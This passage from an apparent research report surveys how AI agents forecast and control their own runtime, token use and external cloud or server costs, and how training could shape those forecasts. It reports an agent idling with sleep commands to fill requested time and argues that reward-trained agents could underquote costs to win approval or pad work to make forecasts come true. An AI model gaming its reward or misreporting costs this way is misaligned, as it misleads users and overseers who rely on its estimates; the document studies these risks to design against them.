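| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 5 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5 of 11 |

The last column comes from a test in which the models predicted which of two tasks would take longer. In these 11 pairs, the task that looked harder finished sooner. For example, a standard beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly trivial task of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds.

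Garikaparthi concludes from GPT-5's score of 18 percent that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. A model that guessed would score that low only 3 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of four models would is 12 percent. The two times also differed by less than 5 percent in three of the pairs. The result is suggestive at best, and all four models are now old.

GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at its highest. Garikaparthi explains that the extra reasoning made the tasks take longer, which brought the actual times closer to the model's estimates. A forecast can therefore look accurate just because the agent is slow.

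### Forecasts on longer tasks

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents in October 2026 on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including coding, office work on a computer and AI research. It measured how well the agents could forecast how long a task will take, work for a requested time, and recall afterwards how long a run took. The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead measure how long a human expert would need for the tasks an agent can complete.

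To test forecasting, the researchers asked each model to estimate how many minutes a task would take, then timed a separate run with no time limit. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and the two OpenAI models ran in Codex.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss | Average overestimate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
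| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times | about 3 times | 0.89 |

The typical miss is an average factor that treats both directions alike. The slope is β in the fitted line

log(forecast) = α + β log(runtime).

When the logarithm of the forecast is plotted against the logarithm of the runtime, a slope of 1 means that a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and a slope of 0 means that every task gets the same forecast. The slope does not measure bias, because forecasts that are always double the runtime also have a slope of 1.

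In a preliminary study of program rebuilding, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. Both estimated roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes and it overestimated by a factor of four. Slopes may be higher in the main study because newer models forecast better, or only because the tasks varied more and were easier to tell apart.

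Sol's bias is large and fairly steady, so a correction would help, but not by much. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing its forecasts by three would reduce the typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6. The remaining error varies from task to task. In another preliminary study, letting agents read the documentation or try the program first did not consistently improve their forecasts, and it made Sol's longer.

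### Working for a requested time

For the second skill, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to work for a full period, such as 5 minutes or 2 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the longest requested period was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Slope within a task | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer |
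|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 0.90 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 0.24 | 1.9 times |

The slope here relates actual runtime to requested runtime, using only runs of the same task. Pooling all tasks would raise Fable's slope to 0.59, but mainly because the researchers requested longer runtimes for tasks that take longer anyway.

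Astra is much better at meeting a requested time than at forecasting how long it will take. An agent can meet a target by checking the clock and adjusting its work, while a forecast requires it to predict the work in advance.

Fable usually worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It exceeded the requested time on 79 percent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 percent of the longest. It adjusted to the requested time much more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. The difference between the models persisted when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code.

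Fable had a clock but did not always check it in time. On one chemistry question that it was asked to spend 75 seconds on, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, measured its time from that check, and answered after 15 minutes. In *Why can't agents tell the time?*, Cockayne (2026) describes an agent that reported using about fifty minutes of a ninety-minute allowance when only four had passed. He suspects that it had never looked at a clock.

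Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to write each of two research papers. The agents could monitor their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. Both finished with hours left and more than half the money unspent, although their papers had not met their own standard.

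### Filling the time

An agent that stops on time may have spent some of that time idle. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. All 14 were among the 49 on-time runs of tasks that required more than answering a question, so they made up 29 percent of that group but 9 percent of all the runs reviewed. In 24 of those 49 runs, Astra rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In only 11 was it clearly still making progress near the end.

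Sleeping uses few tokens, but it keeps the user waiting and any rented machine running. An agent can also sleep to make its own time forecast come true, which matters if training rewards accurate forecasts. Waiting is still correct for some tasks, such as Microsoft's example of watching for concert tickets to go on sale, where the agent gains nothing by reloading the page more often.

More time usually made no difference to the result. For each agent, 62 to 64 percent of tasks scored the same at the longest request as at the shortest, and only 23 to 25 percent scored higher. But on one computer task, Fable scored 36 percent with 15 minutes and 100 percent with an hour. An agent that can't tell these cases apart will waste time on some tasks and stop too soon on others.

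### Recalling the elapsed time

To test recall, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long 23 of their finished runs had taken. The answers were nearly exact when the agents had a tool that gave the elapsed time. Without it, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07, because the record of a run contains many clues, such as dated files and test reports that include how long the tests took.

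When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from multiple-choice science questions. Without those questions, the typical error was a factor of 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The researchers had also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, which makes up most of the work on the science questions, so part of the increase in error may come from that rather than from the missing times.

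Agents may need little sense of time to give a good estimate of how long a task took if they have a full record of it. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, the number of visible events in the record correlated more strongly with runtime than the agents' own reports did. The correlations were 0.91 and 0.86 in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex.

An agent may also know the time and still not act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents fetch fresh information after enough time has passed between messages. According to the essay *coding agents sense of time*, even with timestamps no model agreed with human judgments more than 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent without them.

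### Too few tokens, too many minutes

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a task will take, as Bai and colleagues found, and to overestimate how long it will take. If an agent forecasts a third of the tokens and three times the duration, its forecasts imply that it works at one-ninth of its actual speed. But these results come from different models and tasks, and neither study collected both forecasts from the same agent. Not all models overestimate time, either. The two small models in Garikaparthi's study usually underestimated it.

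The time bias may arise because models learn durations from text about human work. *coding agents sense of time* describes Claude estimating that a feature would take three to four weeks, then finishing it in eleven minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko partly tested this explanation in 4,100 sessions by varying whose time the models were asked to estimate. Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. So the models do not simply repeat human durations, but they may start from them and adjust too little, especially on short tasks, where their estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for people. Testing that directly would require changing the training text.

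*your agents are not time aware* provides evidence against another explanation for the overestimates, that agents forecast a complete job and then quit early. Among runs that scored at least 95 percent, Fable 5 still overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by a factor of 9.9, so the bias was no smaller when the agents had done the work.

The token bias may come partly from agents overlooking how often they reread their context, though Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation. Overlooking rereads would hardly affect time forecasts, because providers process cached text quickly. Agents may also make wrong assumptions about their generation speed or rely on tool durations they saw in training. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say their experiments cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

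### A forecast from logged durations

An undated copy of Claude Code's instructions, posted as *Claude Code System Prompt*, tells the model to plan in steps and give no timelines. But a user with a deadline still needs an estimate, and software can help by logging how long each kind of step takes. In Blahunka's log, for example, a tool call runs from the timestamp of the request to the timestamp of the result.

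In an invented example, an agent guesses that fixing a bug will take an hour. The software instead has the agent estimate how many steps of each kind it will need, then multiplies each count by the duration logged for that kind of step in the same project. After 18 minutes, a clock shows how long the finished steps took.

| Step | Logged duration | Expected number | Forecast at the start | Finished after 18 minutes | Forecast for the rest |
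|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 20 s | 15 | 5 min | 9, in 6 min | 6 × 40 s = 4 min |
| Build | 2 min | 3 | 6 min | 2, in 4 min | 2 min |
| Full test suite | 8 min | 2 | 16 min | 1, in 8 min | 8 min |
| Total | | | 27 min | 18 min | 14 min |

Using the log, the agent lowers its forecast from an hour to 27 minutes. It then sees from the clock that model calls are taking 40 seconds today instead of 20, so it raises the forecast to 32 minutes. It could not have learned about the slowdown from the text of its replies.

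The table also shows that the number of test runs affects the forecast more than the number of model calls. One more run of the test suite would add 8 minutes, or 30 percent of the original forecast, while one more model call would add 20 seconds. In a token forecast, the extra test run would mostly count as one more call. The sum assumes that steps run one after another. If two test suites run side by side, only the slower one adds to the wait, although the user may pay for both.

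Such a clock is easy to provide. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), the software shows a research agent how much of its 24 hours remains each time it prompts the agent to continue, so the agent can choose tests that fit in the time left. The evidence that past durations improve forecasts is weaker. GPT-5's average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times after Garikaparthi told it how far off it had been on one task, but the tasks before and after the feedback were different, and some estimates were still off by a factor of two to four.

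## Estimating charges and load on outside systems

A forecast of an agent's own tokens and minutes leaves out the charges and load its actions create on outside systems. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyze company data, the models cost $14,502 across 9,869 runs, and the agents' BigQuery queries cost another $6,160, or 30 percent of the total. The test capped each query at 20 GiB of data, or about 12 cents, but did not cap the number of queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly ran queries that cost less than half a cent each, spread over 197 model calls, and 41 percent of its query spending went on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100.

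These charges at least appear on a bill. The load that an agent places on a website or a shared database usually does not.

### Fees, meters and open-ended charges

A posted price is a fixed fee per action. For example, AWS charges $0.10 for each check a user requests of the connection between two machines, according to *Amazon VPC*, its price list for private networks. An agent only needs to know how many checks it will request to forecast the cost.

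A metered price depends on a quantity that the agent may not know until it has done the work, such as hours of machine time or gigabytes sent. An open-ended commitment is an hourly charge with no end date. *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* explains that AWS bills for a machine from its launch until someone stops or terminates it. If a user disconnects a session that copies network traffic for inspection from its source, the hourly charge continues until someone deletes the session.

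Suppose an agent has to send 500 GB of files over the Internet from a machine on a private AWS network in Ohio to a customer's server. It creates a NAT gateway, which connects machines on a private network to the Internet, and gives the gateway a public address. The transfer takes five hours, and the account still has its free monthly allowance of 100 GB. The table uses AWS's list prices and leaves out the charge for the machine itself.

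| Item | Price | Quantity | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and address | $0.05 per hour | 5 hours | $0.25 |
| Data passing through the gateway | $0.045 per GB | 500 GB | $22.50 |
| Data sent to the Internet | $0.09 per GB | 400 GB | $36.00 |
| Total if the agent then deletes both | | | $58.75 |
| Gateway and address left running | $0.05 per hour | 730 hours a month | $36.50 a month |

An agent that used only the hourly price would forecast 25 cents, which is 235 times too low because it leaves out the charge for data. If the agent also doesn't delete the gateway and address, within two months they will have cost more than the transfer.

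The price list also includes a type of connection with no hourly or per-gigabyte charge, which the agent could use if the files were going to Amazon's own storage service in the same region. In that case, sending them through the gateway would waste about $23.

*ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software development by agents, expresses the general case as

C = Σ U_k × P_k,

where U_k is the amount used of resource k and P_k is its unit price. It refers readers to cloud providers' calculators for the estimate, on the grounds that existing methods already handle this well. They do handle the prices well, but someone still has to enter the amounts. In the example, the agent could find the data volume by checking the size of the files before it starts. The duration is partly its own decision, so it could schedule the deletion when it creates the gateway.

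### Pricing a change before making it

HashiCorp's Terraform builds cloud systems from a configuration file. Before it changes anything, it can list the resources it would create, alter or destroy. This list does not include prices, according to Infracost's *Terraform Cost Estimation*, so Infracost and others sell tools that add them. These tools look up the price of each resource by type, size and region, then subtract the cost of the current system from the new total to estimate the change in the monthly bill.

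HashiCorp's hosted service can show this figure after Terraform lists the changes and before it makes them, but the feature is off by default. HashiCorp's *Cost estimation overview* includes a sample rule that blocks any single change that would add more than $100 a month. A similar preview would have shown an estimate of at least $7,300 a month for the DN42 agent's five machines. Infracost recommends warning about small increases, requiring approval for larger ones, and blocking only those above a set ceiling.

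The previews are weakest on duration and data volume, the two quantities that matter most in the gateway example. According to Infracost's *Usage costs*, the tool assumes that fixed-price resources run for a whole month. For charges that depend on use, it fills in placeholders meant to come to about $5 a month each, to remind engineers that the service isn't free. It would therefore price the gateway at $32.85 for its hours and about $5 for the data passing through it, when the five-hour job actually costs $0.23 for the hours and $22.50 for the data.

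Previews also miss discounts, machines that the system adds automatically when traffic rises, and resources missing from the tool's price data. Those missing resources may include newer machine and disk types, according to HashiCorp's *AWS resources included in cost estimation*. An agent that reads only the total could mistake an incomplete sum for the full cost, so it should also check the list of unpriced items.

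HashiCorp's sample rule examines one change at a time, so ten changes of $90 a month would all pass. The rule also misses machines that an agent starts with a direct command to the cloud provider, because this produces no list of changes from which to estimate the cost.

### The simulated warehouse

Some external costs depend on a long series of the agent's decisions as well as on prices. Lin and colleagues tested forecasts of such costs in a simulation where a model runs an electronics firm for 24 weeks (22 in an appendix), in two-week turns. The firm starts with $500,000 and an empty warehouse. It orders goods from factories, ships them by sea or air and sells them to five retailers, whose demand comes from a US distributor's real sales records.

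The firm must reach a target amount of cash while staying within limits on total spending, time and storage. One item kept for one week uses one item-week of storage. A large order earns a discount of up to 15 percent but takes up more storage until the goods sell.

This test used the same replay method as the token tests but asked for a separate interval for each of the three resources. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true remaining use 50 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7's 36 percent, GPT-5.2 Instant's 25 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Qwen3-235B's 17 percent each. If an answer counted only when all three intervals were right, and their errors were independent, these results would correspond to each interval being right 56 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the model.

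But the models could have inferred much of the answer from the limits. Only the achievable cases counted toward coverage, and in those Lin and colleagues had set the spending and storage limits at 100 to 120 percent of what the run eventually used, and the time limit at exactly the length of the run. Always predicting a final total between 83 and 100 percent of each limit would therefore have been right every time. The researchers did not tell the models how they had chosen the limits, but even a rough guess that limits are usually close to expected use would have helped.

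Lin and colleagues also compared the midpoints of the intervals with simple extrapolation, which assumes that the firm will continue to use resources at its average rate so far. If C is the amount used in the first k of T turns, the forecast for the rest is

(C/k) × T − C.

A simple rule assumes that the average rate so far will continue, so a firm that has spent $100,000 in 4 of 12 turns would spend another $200,000 in the remaining 8. The models predicted storage better than this rule in most comparisons, especially early in the run. The results for spending were mixed, and the rule often did as well as the models.

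The design of the simulation probably explains part of the difference. The warehouse starts empty and the first goods take at least two turns to arrive, so early extrapolation predicts almost no storage. A model can easily do better by accounting for the orders it has placed. Spending starts with the first order, because factories take a 30 percent deposit, so the average spending rate becomes informative sooner.

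The models also wrongly answered "impossible" in 4 to 15 percent of achievable cases, depending on the model. This is why nearly all the false alarms mentioned earlier came from the warehouse.

### Spare capacity

In the warehouse, the model could at least see its own spending and stock. An agent that uses someone else's server can count its own requests, but their effect depends on how much capacity the server has left. A standard queueing formula shows how much this matters. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and a server can process an average of μ per second, the average response time is

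1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the server can process 100 requests per second and an agent sends it 10.

| Requests per second from other users | Response time without the agent | Response time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| 85 | 67 ms | 200 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | grows for as long as the agent continues |

The agent does the same thing in all three cases. The server's owner can see the numbers in the first column, but the agent can't.

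The table also shows that the delay falls on other users. In the second case, they send 85 requests per second and each takes 133 milliseconds longer, so together they wait an extra 11 seconds for every second the agent runs. The person who set the task isn't billed for this delay, so they have little reason to ask for a forecast of it.

Spare capacity also differs from one resource to another. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* raised the rate of requests to agents from one every two seconds to six per second. Agents answering questions from stored documents ran short of processor time at one request per second. One type of coding task was limited by the disk, while web search hardly slowed down. A load forecast would have to identify which resource will run out first.

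Agents can also make a shortage worse by retrying. If half of all requests fail and the agent repeats each one until it succeeds, the load doubles, which may cause more requests to fail. *ToolSched* (2026) describes this problem for agents on a shared machine. People can usually tell that a machine is busy and coordinate with one another, but an agent in a container is by default unaware of agents in other containers. If its command fails for lack of memory, it may keep retrying it.

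### Automated traffic at Wikimedia

Bots generated at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but only about 35 percent of page views, according to Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. On those figures, a bot's page view generated about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

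Wikimedia caches popular pages in data centers near its readers, and people tend to read the same pages at the same time. Bots also read obscure pages, which the nearby center has to fetch from a main one. A bot that estimated its load by counting page views would therefore underestimate it, and it has no list of which pages are cached.

The bandwidth used for downloading images and video also grew by 50 percent from January 2024, mostly because of bots. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of one of his debates, which doubled normal network traffic. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say that the site should have been able to handle such a surge, but that growing bot traffic had left less capacity for it.

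Most of these bots were collecting training data for AI models, so the figures don't measure agents working on users' tasks. An agent that reads obscure pages would cause the same caching problem, though a single research task involves far fewer such pages.

In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation to Internet engineers, Petrillo and Müller of Wikimedia also describe companies that do not know how much they are costing the organization. The two report that several teams at one large company may download the same data, and that newcomers do not understand the damage and expense they cause. Some bots deliberately get around rate limits, and better forecasts would not prevent that.

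Part of the problem may lie with the website. Commenting on the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its images for over a decade, so even a considerate user had to fetch them one at a time. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk.

### Databases that serve agents

Agents also put a heavy load on databases because they explore by sending many queries. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini make 50 independent attempts at each question in a standard database benchmark. They broke the resulting queries into steps, such as reading a table or joining two. Often fewer than 10 to 20 percent of the steps were distinct, so the database was mostly repeating work.

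This overstates the repetition in ordinary use, since 50 attempts at one question are bound to overlap. But more attempts or more steps raised the success rate by 14 to 70 percent, depending on the setup, so a user who doesn't pay for the database has a reason to run all 50.

In a second experiment, OpenAI's o3 model made two attempts at each of 22 tasks that involved combining information from two databases. It ran an average of 12.67 queries per attempt, of which only 1.26 were meant to answer the whole question. It used the others to explore the data or try out part of an answer. When the researchers told the model where to find relevant information, such as which column to use, the average fell by 18 percent to 10.38.

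Similarly, at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches (separate copies of a database for trying out changes) as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often.

### Signals an agent could use

No published study appears to have tested whether agents can predict the load they will put on other people's systems. An agent could plausibly estimate how many requests it will send, just as it estimates its calls. It would need information from the system's owner to predict how those requests will affect others.

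Many web services already include usage limits in their replies. Headers, which are short lines of data that software reads, can give the number of requests the client has left and the time its allowance renews. If a service allows 60 requests every ten minutes, an agent that needs 300 can work out that it can't send the last 60 until at least 40 minutes after the first. An overloaded service can also refuse a request and give a waiting time before the next attempt. But an allowance shows only what the owner permits, and a server may be overloaded while the agent still has requests left.

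An agent can also base its estimate on a published rule. Wikimedia's policy, as HaeB quotes it, limits bots to two media downloads at a time and 25 megabits per second. That is about 11 GB an hour, so an agent that needs 50 GB of images should expect the download to take at least about four and a half hours.

Software can also respond to congestion without a forecast. *HiveMind* (2026) deals with many agents competing for the same service and draws on two established methods. The first, used by Internet connections, raises the sending rate in small steps and cuts it sharply at any sign of congestion. The second, called a circuit breaker, stops all requests to a failing service until it has had time to recover. Both can run in the software around the model, so they don't depend on the model's judgment.

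Databases could provide a more specific signal. BigQuery's dry run already reports how much data a query would read. Liu and colleagues propose that databases send agents a cost estimate before running an expensive query and suggest ways to reduce it, such as looking only at California instead of the whole United States or combining several queries into one. The database could also report that it has just answered a similar question for another agent. The researchers' experiment tested hints about where to find the data, so it is still unknown whether agents would also run fewer queries if they saw the cost.

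## Training a model to forecast its own costs

The record of every finished run includes its actual cost, so a developer can use old runs to train a model to forecast the cost of new ones. Lin and colleagues tried this with small open models. After training, one model could judge fairly well whether a puzzle run would succeed, but its cost intervals still missed the actual cost about half the time or were too wide to be useful.

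### From logged runs to training data

The method starts with complete runs recorded without forecasts. Software cuts each run before its first turn and after every turn except the last, and labels each cut with the number of tokens the run used after that point. The run in the earlier example used 400, 600, 500 and 700 new tokens, so its labels are 2,200 at the start, then 1,800, 1,200 and 700. If the run failed or exceeded its limit, every cut is labeled "impossible" instead. That label describes only one attempt, and another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

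The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on examples of correct answers. Each example contains the run up to a cut, followed by the right answer. The answer has to be an interval, so the developer also chooses a width. At plus or minus 30 percent, a label of 1,200 becomes 840 to 1,560.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a formula assigns each a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Lin and colleagues set the reward at 1.8 times the tightness score for an interval that contained the true cost, 0.2 for a correct "impossible", and zero for anything else.

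The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban puzzles with one box on a six-by-six grid, which are easier than the puzzles in the tests of large models. The token counts in the logs came from an API, so another model may have produced the runs, in which case Qwen was learning to forecast that model's token use rather than its own.

### Results on Sokoban

| Training | Feasibility accuracy | Coverage | Median error of the midpoint | Average reward |
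|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 66% | 0.021 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 50.0% | 0% | – | 0.100 |
| Fine-tuning, ±10% | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45% | 0.277 |
| … then reinforcement learning | 89.2% | 27.9% | 39% | 0.289 |
| Fine-tuning, ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% | 0.210 |
| … then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% | 0.264 |
| Fine-tuning, ±100 tokens | 90.5% | 52.6% | 43% | 0.095 |
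| … then reinforcement learning | 90.3% | 13.2% | 178% | 0.126 |
| Fine-tuning, ±1,000 tokens | 86.3% | 96.8% | 183% | 0.073 |

The rise in feasibility accuracy from 25.5 to about 90 percent overstates how much the model's judgment improved. Half of the 380 test cases were possible and half impossible, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. The untrained model scored lower, probably because many of its answers broke the required format. Learning the format could account for the first 25 points of the gain. The other 40 points require telling possible cases from impossible ones, although the model might do this partly from simple cues, such as the number of tokens already used.

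Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed because of the reward. Two runs ended with a model that answered "impossible" to everything. On a balanced set, that answer earns 0.2 half of the time, or 0.1 on average, which is nearly five times what the untrained model earned by attempting estimates. A third run reached 90.5 percent accuracy, but the model wrote single numbers instead of intervals. The published reward gives nothing for a single number, so a fault in the scoring probably encouraged these answers.

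Reinforcement learning helped one fine-tuned model and harmed another. It raised the ±30 percent model's coverage by nine points and halved its midpoint error. It cut the ±100-token model's coverage from 52.6 to 13.2 percent, but the reward rose because the remaining correct intervals were much tighter. An interval 200 tokens wide has a tightness of zero if only 200 tokens remain, so most of that model's correct intervals had received almost no reward before reinforcement learning. Their average tightness, calculated from the rewards, rose from about 0.02 to 0.33.

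According to the study's abstract, coverage was at most 47 percent after both training stages. That figure is the best of four Sokoban runs with one model, and coverage after both stages was higher on two other tasks. Fine-tuning alone reached 96.8 percent coverage, but with very wide intervals.

### Results on other tasks

| Task | Model | Feasibility accuracy | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
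| Warehouse (spending) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6% | 78.5% | 0.555 |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 56.7% | 0.258 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 0% | 0.058 |
| Sokoban | Llama-3.1-8B | 78.8% | 0% | 0.155 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 0% | 0.143 |

The Search-R1 result is the most convincing because its midpoints were typically within 9 percent of the true cost. The Warehouse figure is higher, but the model could have learned to infer the answer from the limit if its training cases had the same telltale limits as the test of the large models.

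On SWE-bench, the task closest to what people use agents for, the trained model produced no valid intervals for achievable cases. Only 52.8 percent of its answers followed the format.

The respectable accuracy in the last two rows probably doesn't reflect any skill. Llama had zero coverage, so all of its reward must have come from correct "impossible" answers. Each of those earns 0.2, so an average reward of 0.155 means that at least 77.5 percent of the test cases were impossible. Answering "impossible" every time would therefore have scored about as well as the trained model.

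Lin and colleagues also tested trained models on tasks they had not trained on, where the models earned 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on their original task. In two of the three transfers, coverage was zero, so all of the reward came from answering "impossible".

### A model that changes as it learns

Training a model on its old runs also changes the behaviour it is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict their behaviour in narrow settings, but that behaviour also shifted, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

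Other work suggests that the shift can be harmless. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models to answer questions about themselves, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. All three improved, and some of the improvement transferred to other kinds of question. Refreshing the labels during training made no significant difference. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's predictions matched its later behaviour more closely than the fixed labels it was trained on did. The size of the change probably matters. Zeng and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which leaves most behaviour intact.

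None of these studies trained a model to forecast an agent's costs. A developer can check for drift in those costs directly by rerunning the agent after training and comparing the new token counts with the old ones.

Zeng and colleagues found that models have no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. A trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, before any fine-tuning, the average of other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with a model's actual behaviour, compared with 0.24 for the model's own answers. If the same is true of costs, using a separate predictor such as TokenCast loses no accuracy. Training a separate predictor also leaves the agent unchanged.

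### What a score should reward

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to give whatever forecasts score best, so the formula has to give its best score to an honest forecast. A scoring rule that does this is called proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the standard definition. Let S(p, q) be the average score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities p when the true ones are q. The rule is proper if

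S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

and strictly proper if every dishonest report does worse.

A user usually wants a single figure, such as an amount that the task has a 90 percent chance of staying within. The matching score for that figure is the quantile loss, where lower is better:

- If the cost is above the quote, the loss is 0.9 × (cost − quote).
- If the cost is at or below the quote, the loss is 0.1 × (quote − cost).

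If the true cost is 100, a quote of 60 has a loss of 0.9 × 40 = 36, and a quote of 140 has a loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4. Both quotes are off by 40, but the loss for the low quote is nine times as large.

This lopsided penalty makes the 90 percent figure the best answer. Suppose the cost has a probability x of exceeding the quote. Raising the quote by one token saves 0.9 with probability x and loses 0.1 with probability 1 − x, so it pays as long as

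0.9x > 0.1(1 − x), that is, x > 0.1.

The forecaster should therefore keep raising the quote until the chance of exceeding it has fallen to 10 percent.

For intervals, *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) recommends the Winkler interval score, which is also a penalty. At the 90 percent level, it equals the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. The expected penalty is lowest for the interval with a 5 percent chance of a miss on each side. The paper also proves that, for realistic classes of distributions, no score can do the same for the shortest interval with 90 percent coverage, so a developer should not ask the model for that one.

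The reward that Lin and colleagues used fails this test. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to every remaining token count from 500 to 1,500. The table compares an honest 90 percent interval with the interval that maximizes their reward, coverage times tightness.

| Interval | Chance of containing the cost | Coverage times tightness (higher is better) | Winkler score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
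| 550–1,450 | 90% | 0.12 | 950 |
| 963–1,500 | 54% | 0.30 | about 2,680 |

The narrow interval receives two and a half times as much reward, although it misses nearly half of the time. Lin and colleagues asked for intervals as tight as possible and named no confidence level, so such an interval is consistent with their instructions. The low coverage after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the reward as well as a lack of skill. A user who treated such an interval as a safe range would be wrong nearly half of the time.

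Several groups have trained language models with proper scores, but only on their confidence that an answer is correct. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also uses a proper score. No published study appears to have used the quantile loss or the Winkler score to train a language model to forecast an agent's costs.

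### Quoting low to win approval

A proper score guarantees honesty only if the forecaster gains nothing except the score and can't affect the outcome. An agent that asks for approval and then does the work breaks both conditions. The argument that it will learn to quote too little has four premises:

1. The user approves a task only if the quote is low enough.
2. Training rewards the agent for completed tasks, and it can complete only approved ones.
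3. The agent can change its quote without changing the work.
4. Any penalty for a wrong quote is smaller than the reward for a completed task.

Suppose a user accepts quotes up to $10 and the agent is sure that a job will cost $15. The user refuses an honest quote of $15, so the agent scores zero. A quote of $10 wins the job but incurs a quantile loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If completing the job is worth one point and each unit of loss subtracts less than about 0.22 points, the dishonest quote scores higher. The agent can learn to underquote without intending to deceive, because training reinforces the quotes that came before a reward.

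The fourth premise is the easiest for a developer to change, by making the penalty larger. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that offset an expert's interest in the decision. The designer of such a rule has to know roughly how much the expert stands to gain, which is easier for a developer who sets the agent's rewards than for someone hiring a consultant.

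A larger penalty creates the opposite problem. Nobody learns what a refused task would have cost, so the agent is never penalized for a quote high enough to get the task refused. If the agent were rewarded only for accuracy, it could avoid every difficult job by quoting a thousand dollars. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that an ordinary proper score does not produce truthful reports when only the chosen action's result is visible. A developer could run a random sample of refused tasks anyway and give them extra weight in the score, but would then be paying for work that nobody approved.

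A simpler remedy is to remove the second premise by training the forecast on runs that happen regardless of the quote, as the logged runs in the recipe do. The incentive to quote low returns if the developer later trains the same model on live tasks where users approve or refuse its quotes. Apart from using logged runs, these remedies appear to be untested on language models that forecast costs. The prediction that training would push their quotes down also appears to be untested.

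### Making the forecast come true

Rewarding accuracy can also distort the work itself. This argument needs three premises:

1. The agent earns more when its actual cost is close to its forecast.
2. The agent partly controls the actual cost.
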